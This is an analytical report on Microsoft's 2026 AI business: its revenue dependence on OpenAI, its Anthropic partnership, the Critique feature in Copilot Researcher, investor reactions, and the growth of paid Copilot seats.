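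OpenAI's new freedom to use other clouds hasn't reduced its payments to Microsoft yet. The record $10 billion came in the first full quarter after the April amendment. That quarter is a weak test, because OpenAI had already committed to $250 billion of services and will keep spending for years. Any shift would appear first in new contracts. In October 2025, Microsoft lost its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's new computing orders before they went to a competitor.

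### Does 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue come from OpenAI?

The best-known estimate of this dependence is that OpenAI accounts for around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. Corden (2026) brought it to a wide audience on 6 August 2026 in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, published on Windows Central, and credited it to "recent analysis". Newsquawk, a financial news service, reported the same percentage alongside the $24.1 billion and attributed both to disclosures, without naming an analyst or a method.

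The sources therefore don't show who calculated the percentage. Newsquawk's headline implies that Microsoft gave it, but the note on OpenAI in the annual report contains only the $24.1 billion. Someone seems to have divided that amount by an estimate of Microsoft's total AI revenue.

It is possible to redo the division. In its April earnings release, Microsoft (2026) put its AI business at an annual run rate of $37 billion, up 123% on a year earlier. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so $37 billion implies about $9.25 billion for January to March. Growth of 123% a year is equivalent to about 22% a quarter:

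*2.23^(1/4) ≈ 1.22*

Working backwards and forwards from that quarter at this pace gives an estimate for the whole fiscal year.

| Quarter | Estimated AI revenue |
|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $6.19 billion |
| October to December 2025 | $7.57 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $9.25 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.30 billion |
| Fiscal year 2026 | $34.31 billion |

OpenAI's $24.1 billion is 70% of that total. The original analyst may have used a different method, but simple arithmetic can reasonably produce the same number. Dividing by the run rate instead would give 65%.

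This estimate is uncertain because the two figures may not cover the same things. OpenAI's payments could include ordinary cloud storage or the revenue share, and Microsoft may not count either as part of its AI business. If $5 billion of the payments were excluded, OpenAI's share would drop to 56%. It would drop below half only if about $7 billion were excluded.

If OpenAI paid for 70%, all other customers together paid about $10 billion, which would have to cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and other companies' purchases of AI services on Azure. But Microsoft 365 Copilot alone would bring in $10.8 billion a year from 30 million seats at the list price of $30 a month. Microsoft had fewer seats for much of the year and gives discounts, so the estimate could still be right, but it leaves little revenue for the other products. The true share is probably more than half but somewhat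 lower than 70%.

Corden's headline also describes a broader category of revenue than the calculation measures. The 70% includes only what OpenAI pays Microsoft as a customer. It excludes a law firm's payments for Copilot, for example, even if the firm's work in Copilot runs entirely on GPT. Counting all AI revenue that relies on OpenAI in any way would add much of Copilot's revenue and Azure's sales of GPT models to developers, so the share would be higher than 70%. Adding Claude to Researcher might reduce that broader share a little, but it doesn't affect what OpenAI pays for Azure.

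### What is the stake worth to Microsoft?

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27% in October 2025 to about 25% by June 2026, according to the *Form 10-K*, because OpenAI raised money from other investors. The smaller stake could still be worth more if those investors paid a high enough price. The stake was valued at $135 billion in October 2025, less than 4% of Microsoft's market value of at least $3.6 trillion at the end of that year. If OpenAI collapsed, the lost cloud revenue would therefore hurt Microsoft's shareholders more than the lost stake.

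The effect on reported profit is smaller still, and erratic. Each quarter Microsoft calculates what it would receive if OpenAI distributed its net assets at book value, and reports the change as a profit or loss. It doesn't record the stake at market value. On 30 June it carried all its holdings of this type at a combined $12.0 billion, so the OpenAI stake was recorded at less than a tenth of its October valuation.

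| Period | Effect of OpenAI stake on Microsoft's net income |
|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 | $3.6 billion loss |
| Fiscal year 2026 | $5.0 billion gain |
| July to September 2025 | $3.1 billion loss |
| July to September 2026 | $0.2 billion gain |

The gain in fiscal 2026 came mainly from OpenAI's reorganisation, so it is a poor measure of how well OpenAI's business was doing. Even with the reorganisation, the gain was less than 4% of Microsoft's net income of $133.7 billion. Microsoft also publishes profit figures that exclude the effects of its OpenAI investment, so investors can judge the rest of the company separately.

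Microsoft's stake in OpenAI gives it a reason to want OpenAI to succeed, even against Copilot. Suppose a company spends $360,000 a year on 1,000 Copilot seats at list price, then moves all of that spending to ChatGPT. OpenAI would pay Microsoft 20% of that, or $72,000, if the revenue share covers the sale and payments haven't reached the cap. Microsoft would also own a quarter of a slightly larger business, and might rent OpenAI the computing power to serve the customer. Microsoft would still be worse off than if the customer had stayed, but the partnership would make up for part of the loss.

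### Did Critique lead to the April amendment?

Microsoft released Critique on 30 March, and the companies announced the amendment four weeks later, on 27 April. The timing suggests a connection. Perhaps OpenAI saw a competitor's model correcting its own and demanded more freedom in return, or perhaps Microsoft used the launch to show that it no longer needed exclusivity.

The terms give little support to either story. Most concern where OpenAI may sell and how the companies divide revenue. None limits Microsoft's use of rival models or gives it new permission to use them, and neither company's statement mentions Copilot, Critique or Anthropic. Microsoft had already been using Claude in Copilot for six months, so it didn't need a new contract to do so.

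OpenAI also had its own reasons to renegotiate. Foley pointed out that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud when it and Microsoft announced the amendment. Under the October terms, OpenAI could run ChatGPT on another company's cloud but generally couldn't run its developer service there. It would have wanted to remove that restriction whether or not Claude was reviewing reports in Researcher.

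Microsoft and OpenAI had begun loosening their ties well before Critique. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI accepted that Microsoft could pursue AGI with other companies. Those changes were better evidence that the April amendment was coming than Critique, a feature in an early-access program. At most, Critique was another sign that the two companies were moving apart, along with the addition of Claude to Copilot and Microsoft's investment in Anthropic.

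Dates from the negotiations would be the most useful evidence of whether Critique caused the amendment. If the companies agreed on the main terms before anyone at OpenAI knew about Critique, it can't have been the cause. Emails or board papers in which either side cited Critique as a reason would suggest that it was, as would an unpublished clause about how Microsoft may combine OpenAI's models with a competitor's. Without such evidence, Critique probably came before the amendment but didn't cause it, and both happened because Microsoft and OpenAI each wanted more partners.

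### Is Microsoft becoming dependent on Anthropic?

Microsoft now has the same kinds of ties to Anthropic as to OpenAI, but on a much smaller scale. It uses Anthropic's models, sells it computing on Azure and has invested in it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models for Copilot | Rights through 2032, including model weights | A promise of continued access |
| Price to Microsoft | No extra charge for the models | On track for more than $2 billion a year |
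| Commitment to buy from Azure | A further $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 | $30 billion, agreed in November 2025 |
| Share of its sales for Microsoft | 20% through 2030, up to a cap | None announced |
| Microsoft's investment | About 25% of the company | Up to $5 billion promised |

Microsoft's investment in Anthropic has already visibly raised its profits. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on the stake in April to June 2026, which added 33 cents to earnings per share. The OpenAI stake added only seven cents that quarter, based on the two sets of figures in Microsoft's July results (Microsoft, 2026). Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* listed a larger OpenAI gain of $3.4 billion. That figure may be before tax and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses,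 because the net effect in Microsoft's results was only about $0.5 billion.

Microsoft's accounts don't list its Anthropic stake by name, but they suggest a rough ceiling of $9.4 billion on its recorded value in June. That figure assumes Microsoft had invested the full $5 billion and no more, and that Anthropic accounted for all of the year's $4.4 billion of unrealised gains on shares Microsoft still held. It would be large for an investment less than a year old, but far below the $135 billion valuation of the OpenAI stake.

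Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changes how the stake will affect Microsoft's results. While Anthropic was private, Microsoft could generally record a higher value only after an observable transaction, such as a new funding round. Under the accounting rules in its annual report, Microsoft values shares that have a market price at that price and counts price changes as profit or loss. Its quarterly profit will therefore probably move with Anthropic's share price for as long as it keeps the stake.

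Anthropic matters to Azure as a customer but couldn't replace OpenAI. Its $30 billion commitment is about an eighth of the $250 billion that OpenAI promised a month earlier. TechCrunch noted that Microsoft singled out Anthropic in January when explaining a 230% rise in new commercial bookings. But Amazon is still Anthropic's main cloud partner.

Copilot depends less on Anthropic than it seemed to in March, because Cowork can now run on OpenAI's models too. But Microsoft has weaker contractual protection with Anthropic than with OpenAI. It has rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, even if the two companies fall out. With Anthropic, Microsoft announced a promise of access across its Copilot products, but no end date and no rights to the model weights. In June, Copilot's requests to Claude still went to Anthropic's servers, so Microsoft couldn't keep the service running by itself. Anthropic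 could also raise its prices when the current terms run out, and Microsoft's best response would be to move the work back to OpenAI.

Anthropic and Microsoft sell to the same businesses, and Anthropic's Claude Cowork competes directly with Copilot Cowork, which gives Anthropic a reason to bargain hard. Microsoft's annual report lists "AI-first application companies" among Office's competitors. It doesn't name any, but the description fits both OpenAI and Anthropic, Microsoft's main model suppliers.

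Microsoft is less protected against Anthropic's success than against OpenAI's. If the company with 1,000 Copilot seats moved its $360,000 to Claude instead of ChatGPT, Microsoft would receive no share of the sale under the terms announced so far. It would earn Azure revenue only if Anthropic ran the work there, and its stake in Anthropic would gain very little. Customers who come to trust Claude inside Copilot may also start buying from Anthropic directly.

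This gives Microsoft a reason to keep Claude behind its own menu, router and security rules, where the customer's contract is with Microsoft. It also gives Microsoft a reason to keep OpenAI strong. OpenAI and Anthropic are each Microsoft's best alternative to the other, so Microsoft would be in a much worse position if either fell far behind.

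## How did commentators and investors read the move?

Commentators mostly explained Critique as an attempt to get more people to use Copilot, a move away from OpenAI, or an effort to make Microsoft's platform matter more than any model on it. Later events fit the platform explanation best. Investors hardly reacted. Microsoft's shares rose about 1% on launch day, but little connects the rise to Critique, and none of the analysts' notes that were reported that spring singled out the feature.

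### More users, or better reports?

Reuters treated the launch as a sales effort. Sophia, in *Microsoft unveils AI upgrades, rolls out Copilot Cowork to early-access customers*, called it the latest move to improve Microsoft's AI and "boost adoption", and cited competition from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Cowork. GeekWire took the same view, noting that only about 3% of Microsoft's commercial Office users had a paid Copilot seat in January.

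Microsoft's small number of paying customers doesn't explain why it had Claude review GPT's drafts instead of, say, cutting the price. Microsoft surely wanted more customers, but that was true of almost every Copilot release in 2026. Limiting Critique to Frontier also made it a slow way to win new ones. Microsoft executives described the feature as available now, but Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Researcher Gets a Two-Brain Upgrade* qualified that with "sorta, kinda".

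Microsoft explained the move as a way to improve quality. Herskowitz told Reuters that customers would "get the benefits of the models working together". Smith (2026) accepted that account in *Microsoft Refines Research Agent's Depth, Quality By Tapping Anthropic and OpenAI Models* and didn't discuss Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI. Citing Microsoft, Smith reported that Critique improved breadth and depth of analysis by 32% and presentation by 46%, compared with Researcher on a single model.

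Those percentages suggest that the gains of 3.33 points for analysis and 3.04 for presentation in Microsoft's launch post are points added to the overall score. If 3.33 points was a 32% improvement, Researcher had scored only about 10.4 for analysis without Critique, and by the same reasoning about 6.6 for presentation. Those scores would be implausibly low out of 100 for a product that reached 57.4 overall, but they make sense as each dimension's contribution to the total. In that case, Critique added almost nine points to Researcher's total, and the smaller estimate of about three is wrong. Researcher on one model would then have been slightly behind Perplexity, which makes the quality explanation stronger.

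### Moving away from OpenAI, and then from Anthropic

Constellation Research read the move as diversification away from OpenAI and a bet that Microsoft could stand out through "context and orchestration". Context, which Microsoft was promoting under the name Work IQ, is the company data that Copilot gives to a model. Orchestration means deciding which model does what.

Adding a second outside supplier reduces Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI but not on outside suppliers in general. At the time, daily.dev's *Microsoft's Copilot makes Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT team up* agreed that Microsoft was betting on its data and trust layer, but noted that the company was also relying more heavily on models it didn't own.

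Microsoft was already working on that problem, as the July reports about its MAI models showed. When Microsoft moved some Excel and Outlook prompts to its own models, Stan described the change as gradually reducing its reliance on OpenAI and Anthropic, while Wheatley described it as cost cutting. Earlier comments by Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's model development, fit both descriptions. He said in June that Microsoft paid Anthropic a lot of money and aimed to reduce and eventually eliminate that cost, according to IT之家's *微软自研AI模型MAI开始接手Office应用 逐步替代OpenAI和Anthropic* (2026). The article added that Microsoft's period of discounted access to OpenAI's technology was getting shorter, and that Suleyman's team wanted to ensure the company never had to accept whatever price the leading laboratories asked. *Microsoft remplace les modèles d'OpenAI et d'Anthropic au sein de GitHub Copilot*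 reported that Nadella planned to extend the change to Copilot Chat and PowerPoint.

Taken literally, Suleyman's goal would make Anthropic a temporary supplier while Microsoft moves to its own models. The $2 billion a year that Parekh reported in October, four months after Suleyman spoke, doesn't show that shift yet.

Constellation was right that Microsoft was diversifying, but OpenAI was not the obvious loser. By the autumn, Microsoft had moved some of the work in Office back from Claude to GPT. Constellation also expected Amazon and Google Cloud to adopt the approach, since both sell models from several companies. Selling a choice of models was already normal, so the forecast comes true only if one of them uses competing models on the same task. It remains unconfirmed whether either has done so.

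### Does the lock-in move to Microsoft?

Companies had asked for several models so that they wouldn't be stuck with one supplier. David Berry of Directions on Microsoft, a firm that advises companies on Microsoft's products, argued that adding Claude gives them this choice but locks them in to Microsoft instead, because Copilot becomes the "control layer" above the competing models.

Suppose an insurer has 2,000 Copilot seats and has built 40 agents in Copilot Studio to read its claims files. If GPT becomes expensive or falls behind, Microsoft can use Claude instead, and the insurer may not notice. But if Microsoft raises its own prices, the insurer can leave only by rebuilding the agents somewhere else, connecting them to its files and setting up the permissions again, which gets harder with every agent it adds.

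"Transfer" is probably too strong a word. The insurer already depended on Microsoft, and through it on OpenAI, before Claude arrived. It now depends less on OpenAI. It depends more on Microsoft, but mainly because it has put more of its work into Copilot, which could have happened with a single model too. The choice of model was also limited. In June, Berry listed Cowork and the AI features in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, as products that ran only on Claude.

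Berry also warned that Microsoft might recover the cost of Claude by charging both per user and for usage, which would make customers' bills harder to predict.

Microsoft had already hinted at this on its April earnings call. *Microsoft FY 3Q'26*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives (2026), reports that Microsoft told investors a seat entitles the customer to a certain amount of usage, with "overages" beyond it. Four days after Berry updated the report in June, Microsoft released Cowork worldwide with a separate charge for each task. Berry was right about the form of the pricing, but it is less certain that the second supplier caused it, because an agent that works for an hour is expensive to run on any company's model.

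In March, after the announcement of Cowork, Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, wrote that Microsoft "is seeking to commoditize its complements". Complements are products that people use together with a company's own, and the company gains when they are cheap and easy to replace. A maker of games consoles, for example, gains from cheap televisions. Microsoft's complements are AI models. Thompson's reservation was that Anthropic had integrated its product well enough for Microsoft to build a new bundle on it, which is hard to do with an interchangeable part.

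OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took this objection further in an interview with Thompson that MBI Deep Dives reproduced. Altman no longer saw a model and its harness as "entirely separable things" and expected them to merge further. AI companies increasingly train their models to use particular tools, so a model could do worse in Microsoft's software than in its maker's own. Microsoft would then lose some quality each time it swapped models. Altman admitted this outcome would be in OpenAI's interest.

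Cowork's quick move from Claude to GPT-5.6 is evidence against Altman's view, although Microsoft may have had to rework the harness to make it possible.

By the second half of the year, Microsoft was also describing its AI strategy as a platform strategy. After the July results, Gao (2026) wrote in *Behind Microsoft's AI strategy to sharpen platform edge* that Microsoft no longer presented AI as a race to build the best model and wanted to be the place where customers choose among many. Lamanna called Copilot "the Costco of AI", a phrase Parekh used in an October headline. Costco is an American warehouse chain that charges a membership fee and sells its own brand next to other companies' products. The comparison works quite well because Copilot charges for each seat and offers Microsoft's models next to its suppliers', although in auto mode Copilot usually chooses the model for the customer.

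### What did the sceptics say?

Some of the sharpest criticism of Critique came from social media comments that Office Watch collected without naming the writers. One commenter thought that sending a question to several models was easy and that the hard part was "knowing when to trust which model's output on the same question".

Critique settles this by always giving Claude the last word. That works as long as Claude corrects more errors than it introduces, and the accuracy gain in Microsoft's tests suggests that it did. But this could change whenever OpenAI or Anthropic releases a new model, so Microsoft would have to keep testing.

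The same commenter argued that such systems "only work if the models have genuinely different failure modes". That is too strong, because a reviewer can notice that a claim has no citation even if it would have made the same claim itself. But strong models make many of the same mistakes, which does limit what a second vendor can add. A third objection, made as a joke, was that Microsoft's answer to one AI making things up was to have several vote on which invention sounded most professional. Critique doesn't hold a vote, so the joke fits some other multi-model systems better.

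Of the named critics, Berry (2026) wrote most directly about Critique. *Dual-Model Researcher*, published four weeks after the launch, found that using two models might make Researcher's first drafts more reliable and reduce the risk of bias. It also found that expert review and source checking were still essential, and that companies lacked the controls and reports they needed to supervise the agent. This criticism is modest, but it matters to a company deciding what to pay for, because if an employee still has to check every source, Critique improves the report without saving much checking time.

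MBI Deep Dives had a broader doubt, which was whether customers want several models at all. It called the idea a "mirage" and based this on figures for Microsoft Foundry, the service for developers:

- In October 2025, Microsoft reported 80,000 Foundry customers.
- In January 2026, about 1,500 of them used both OpenAI and Anthropic models.
- In April, that number had doubled to about 3,000, and just over 10,000 customers had used more than one model of any kind.

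Roughly 90% of customers were probably still using a single model, and fewer than 4% used both of Microsoft's main suppliers. The newsletter compared this with cloud computing. Experts had advised companies to spread their work across several providers, but most chose one because running two is a constant expense, while the harm from lock-in is uncertain and comes later.

This is good evidence about developers, who have to connect and test a second model themselves. It is weaker evidence about Copilot, where Microsoft does that work and an employee can use several companies' models without having wanted to. The Foundry numbers were also changing quickly. If the fivefold growth Nadella reported in July refers to the same group, that group had grown to about 7,500, still less than a tenth of 80,000.

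### Why the 1% rise says little about Critique

TechCentral's version of the Reuters report added that Microsoft's shares rose about 1% on Monday 30 March but were heading for a quarterly fall of nearly 25%, their worst since the 2008 financial crisis. Microsoft did better than the market that day. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.4%, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 0.7%, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 3/30/2026* (2026).

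| | 30 March | 31 March | January to March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About +1% | +3.1% | −23% |
| S&P 500 | −0.4% | +2.9% | About −5% |
| Nasdaq | −0.7% | +3.8% | −7% |

Microsoft outperformed the Nasdaq by about 1.7 percentage points on launch day. A gap of that size between one stock and an index is ordinary, and it narrowed the next day. Zhitong's *Microsoft Q1 cumulative decline of 23% marks the worst quarterly performance* (2026) reported a 3.12% rise for Microsoft on 31 March, but the Nasdaq rose more. The market as a whole was reacting to the war between the United States and Iran. Stocks fell on Monday as oil prices climbed, and *Stock Market Update* attributed Tuesday's rally to signs that both countries' leaders were willing to end the conflict.

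The size of the rise also makes Critique an unlikely cause. One percent of Microsoft was worth roughly $27 billion at the time. All 15 million Copilot seats would have brought in $5.4 billion a year at list price, so investors would have had to value Critique at about five years of Copilot sales.

Microsoft also announced the wider release of Copilot Cowork that day. Investors had more reason to care about Cowork than about Critique, because they feared that AI agents would replace the subscription software that companies like Microsoft sell. Kahn had described Cowork three weeks earlier as part of Microsoft's effort to calm that fear. Because both announcements came on the same morning, their effects on the share price would be hard to separate, even with minute-by-minute data.

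Financial results move the shares much more. Microsoft reported better-than-expected earnings on 28 January, and its shares closed down 10% the next day. The drop erased $357 billion in market value, the company's largest one-day loss in dollars, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft's historic plunge* (2026).

Microsoft's stock fell 23% over the whole quarter while the Nasdaq fell 7%, so the quarter is more informative about Copilot than launch day. Moneywise's *Microsoft just had its worst quarter on Wall Street* (2026) linked the decline to doubts about whether Microsoft's AI investments would pay off, and quoted a concern that Copilot had not lived up to expectations. Microsoft hoped to fix that problem with features like Critique.

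### What analysts wrote that spring

None of the published accounts of analysts' notes from late March and April mentions Critique. Analysts did write about Copilot, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most who lowered their price targets still recommended Microsoft's shares.

| Firm | When | Price target | Main points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melius | Before the April results | Cut from $430 to $400 | Copilot's reorganisation, sharing of intellectual property with OpenAI, computing capacity |
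| BNP Paribas | 9 April | Cut from $659 to $556 | Computing capacity, spending, competition from Anthropic |
| Oppenheimer | 27 April | Cut from $630 to $515 | AI disruption to Microsoft 365, spending, competition |
| Bank of America | 30 April | $500 | Model providers may innovate faster than Microsoft |
| TD Cowen | After the April results | Kept at $540 | Better Copilot adoption, new Anthropic work on Azure |

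Stefan Slowinski of BNP Paribas came closest to discussing Critique. In Benzinga's *Microsoft's 'Copilot Code Red'* (2026), he attributed investors' frustration to Copilot's limited success and described a "code red" effort by Nadella to improve it, with new features due throughout the year. Critique would count as one of those features, but Slowinski named only the E7 bundle and treated Anthropic as a competitor.

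Slowinski also addressed investors' worry that Microsoft was leaving too little computing capacity for paying Azure customers. In the previous quarter, Microsoft had used about 30% of its new cloud capacity for its own purposes, such as Copilot and developing models. Slowinski thought Azure could still beat forecasts even if that share rose to 50%. Benzinga's *Microsoft Azure Still Poised To Crush Estimates Despite $150 Billion Spending Fears* (2026) reported that the lower price target assumed more capacity would go to Microsoft's own products.

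Critique bears on this concern because Copilot's requests to Claude left Azure, so Claude's review cost Microsoft money but didn't use its scarce chips. A GPT reviewer would have used those chips instead, assuming Microsoft ran the model itself.

Analysts and commentators also disagreed about whether distance from OpenAI was good news. Many commentators saw a second supplier as a sensible precaution. But *Melius cuts Microsoft stock price target on Copilot concerns* listed weak sharing of intellectual property with OpenAI among the reasons for the cut. MarketBeat reported on 28 April that BMO Capital Markets had lowered its target from $575 to $505, and named the revised OpenAI licence as a near-term difficulty for Microsoft. MBI Deep Dives pointed out that Microsoft had once told investors that exclusive access to OpenAI's models was a decisive advantage. Investors who believed this had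 reason to see a looser partnership as a loss.

These notes presented Anthropic as a competitor to Office or a customer of Azure, and hardly at all as the supplier of Copilot's second model. *Oppenheimer cuts Microsoft stock price target on AI concerns* described the threat to Microsoft 365 from AI in general, and TheStreet's *Bank of America raises Microsoft stock forecast after earnings* (2026) described the risk from model providers. By contrast, AllMind's *TD Cowen reiterates Buy on Microsoft stock, cites Azure growth* reported that a new Anthropic workload could help Azure grow faster in the second half of the year. Investors could value Azure revenue from Anthropic more easily than an improvement in Copilot's research reports.

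### From Copilot's problems to Azure's growth

The July reports on MAI models gave investors a more concrete financial argument than Critique did, because cheaper in-house models could ease the spring's concerns about spending and capacity.

In August the discussion turned to how much of Microsoft's AI revenue came from OpenAI, but by October it centered on Azure. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* that the shares rose about 4% in after-hours trading on 28 October, after Azure revenue grew by more than 48%. Azure brought in $33.17 billion, about $850 million more than analysts had forecast. That difference made up more than half of the amount by which Microsoft's total revenue beat expectations. Nadella also reported strong growth in Copilot users but declined to say how many paid seats there were.

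The same results made the cost of a second supplier harder for investors to see. Microsoft had reported Office and Azure in separate segments for 11 years, but it now combines them in one called Agents and Infra, which had $76.8 billion of revenue in the quarter. If paying Anthropic lowers the profit on Copilot, a good quarter for Azure can mask the drop in the segment's results.

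## Has Copilot adoption grown, and did Critique help?

Copilot's paid seats rose from 15 million to over 30 million in the first half of 2026, and Microsoft says use kept growing over the summer. Critique can explain very little of this growth, because few customers could use it. Having several model suppliers probably helped more, by improving Copilot's work in Excel and PowerPoint, but the public figures don't show how much of the growth came from that rather than from discounts, bundling and a bigger sales effort.

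### From 15 million seats to over 30 million

Microsoft (2026) gave its first count of paid Copilot seats on 28 January, when it had sold 15 million and had more than 450 million commercial Microsoft 365 subscribers. Foley (2026) noted that the count excludes consumers who pay for Copilot. It also excludes employees who use Copilot Chat, a basic version that comes with an ordinary business subscription. Microsoft said it had "multiples more" Chat users than paid seats.

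| Quarter ending | Paid Copilot seats | Share of 450 million subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 15 million | 3.3% |
| 31 March 2026 | Over 20 million | About 4.4% |
| 30 June 2026 | Over 30 million | About 6.7% |
| 30 September 2026 | Not disclosed | Unknown |

The later percentages are slightly too high if the base kept growing at 5% or 6% a year.

Microsoft released Critique on 30 March, one day before the end of the quarter in which Copilot passed 20 million seats, so Critique had almost nothing to do with the first five million new seats. Growth was already speeding up before the release. New seats were up more than 160% year on year in October to December, and 250% in January to March. Growth sped up again afterwards, and in July Microsoft (2026) reported that net additions had more than doubled from one quarter to the next.

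In October, Parekh relayed a report that Copilot's corporate users had more than doubled since the start of the year, to over 30 million. This figure is probably July's seat count, relabeled as users. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, also described July's 30 million seats as paid users.

### Why a seat is not a user

Companies pay for Copilot seats whether or not employees use them, and many employees apparently don't. Jacob Andreou, who runs Copilot, told staff in an internal memo that only 20 to 30% of paying users opened it in a given week, according to IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption*. *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026) attributed the same range to surveys of businesses, so the origin of the figure is uncertain. Andreou also said that paying users made up under 4.5%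 of the base, which matches the spring's 20 million seats. If 20 to 30% of those seats were used in a given week, that would be four to six million people.

Nadella was much more positive on the July earnings call. He said that average weekly engagement with Copilot was on par with Outlook and Teams, which most office workers open every day. The two accounts are consistent only if Nadella's average leaves out employees who never open Copilot. He also said that customers now reached "high usage" in days instead of months. Microsoft defines high usage as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month, so an employee who tries Copilot once a month counts towards that 80%.

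On 28 October, Microsoft switched to other measures. Nadella said daily users had risen nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, and user satisfaction had improved nearly 20% in the quarter (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). When an analyst asked about the number of seats, the chief financial officer, Amy Hood, confirmed that Microsoft had not disclosed it.

These measures can diverge widely. A hypothetical architecture firm has 1,000 seats and 100 employees who use Copilot every day, five of whom run long Cowork tasks that consume credits. It counts as 1,000 seats, 100 daily users and one customer consuming credits. If another 50 employees start using Copilot daily, daily users rise by 50% with no new seats. Buying 500 more seats that nobody uses would raise the seat count by 50% but leave daily users unchanged.

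Credits are a separate measure because they pay only for the longer agent tasks that a seat doesn't cover, as Millward (2026) explained in *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business*. The number of customers consuming credits grew by more than 75% in the quarter, but a bank with 10,000 heavy users counts the same as a firm with one. Microsoft also plans to turn this billing on by default for small businesses, though it has postponed the date more than once. That change could make the number jump even if no customer decides to buy more.

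It also isn't clear who counts as a daily user. Wheatley took Nadella to mean users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Nadella didn't say whether he included people on the unpaid Chat. The next figures may be even harder to interpret because Microsoft has combined its consumer and business apps (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'*). The combined app arrived in October, so it probably did little to raise the numbers for July to September.

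Satisfaction is the vaguest of these measures. Nadella said in July that scores had doubled over three quarters, but he gave neither the scores nor the scale, and a low score can double easily. Satisfaction also depends on which other tools people have tried. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) cites an earlier survey in which software developers' rating of Microsoft's Copilot fell by 48 points after they tried Cursor, a competing coding tool.

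Despite these reservations, Copilot clearly grew. Companies paid for twice as many seats in June as in December. If Microsoft measured daily use consistently, more employees were also using Copilot.

### What else changed in 2026?

Microsoft changed so much about Copilot in 2026 that almost any improvement could claim some credit.

| Change | When | How it could have raised adoption |
|---|---|---|
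| Claude in Excel and PowerPoint | Optional in Excel by January, default in both from May | Better results in the apps customers had complained about |
| Discounts of 20 to 40% | Common by April | A seat at $18 to $24 a month instead of $30 |
| Agent mode in Word, Excel and PowerPoint | Default from late April | More work done inside documents, with no setting to find |
| E7 bundle | On sale from 1 May | Copilot included with security and identity tools |
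| Copilot Cowork | Worldwide from 16 June | Long jobs that Copilot could not do before |
| Usage-based billing | From the summer | A way to try expensive agents on a few tasks |
| Stronger models, such as GPT-5.6 | From July | Better answers without a new feature |
| More advertising and new sales methods | Throughout the year | More companies hear about Copilot and get help using it |

The E7 bundle may account for a large part of the growth in April to June. Two months after it went on sale, Microsoft reported that hundreds of large customers had bought "millions of seats", and the accounting firm EY had deployed it to 400,000 employees. If Microsoft includes these seats in its Copilot total, as seems likely, E7 could account for at least two million of the ten million new seats. The net gain would be smaller if many buyers already had Copilot. Some buyers may also have wanted the security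 tools more than the assistant.

Price is a simpler explanation. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported in April that discounts of 20 to 40% had become the norm, and found the same range in July. A company that refused Copilot at $30 may buy it at $18, even if the product hasn't changed.

On the April call, Hood attributed Microsoft's spring results to "strong execution and improving product quality". Microsoft also reported higher spending on Copilot advertising. In July it announced plans to place 6,000 engineers and industry experts with customers to help them use AI. It had also combined its consumer and business Copilot work, according to its *Announcing Copilot leadership update*. By July it had cut Copilot's response times by 25% in a single quarter, and users could easily notice faster answers without knowing or caring which company's model wrote them.

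In November, Microsoft began limiting Copilot Chat for people without a paid licence, as Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses*. The limits will be another influence on the next seat count, because they give employers whose staff run into them a new reason to buy seats.

### Could Critique have sold many seats?

People need a paid Copilot seat to use Critique, so it can raise the number of seats only if a company likes Researcher's reports enough to buy more, or to keep some it would otherwise have cancelled.

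Few companies could make that judgement, because Critique was still an early-access feature of one agent and required an administrator to allow Anthropic's models. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a tenth of the 20 million seats in the spring met those conditions, and a quarter of the people in those seats used Researcher, Critique would have reached 500,000 people. If every ten of them persuaded their employer to buy one extra seat, Critique would account for 50,000 seats, or 0.5% of the ten million that Microsoft added in the following quarter.

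Several of the largest deals also came from places where Claude was off by default. NHS England is rolling out Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff, and in October Volkswagen announced plans for more than 330,000 employees. Neither organization could have tried Critique on its own work unless its administrators had turned Claude on. Microsoft linked the NHS decision to a trial in which staff saved an average of 43 minutes a day, a result that concerns everyday tasks rather than long research reports.

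Microsoft has published no figure for how many people use Researcher or Critique. Nadella mentioned Critique once on the April call, as a way to use several models together, and said that monthly active use of Microsoft's own agents had grown sixfold since the start of the year. Researcher is one of those agents, but he didn't give a separate figure for it. Critique was only a month old, so it can't have caused much of a rise that began in January. Nadella had already reported "strong momentum" for Researcher in January, two months before Critique launched.

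His prepared remarks in July didn't mention Critique, and nobody brought up Critique or Researcher on the October call. His October example of several models working together was Copilot Fusion, a new GitHub feature that he said gave top-level results up to 40% faster and at up to 77% lower cost. Executives tend to publicise good numbers, so the silence is weak evidence that Critique's numbers were not impressive. But Critique may also have gone unmentioned because an early-access feature is small beside a business with 30 million seats.

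No customer seems to have said publicly that Critique led it to buy Copilot. AT&T, which has about 18,000 seats, praised Copilot as a whole, telling The Information that it relied on Copilot for the "lion's share" of its personal productivity automation, according to Parekh.

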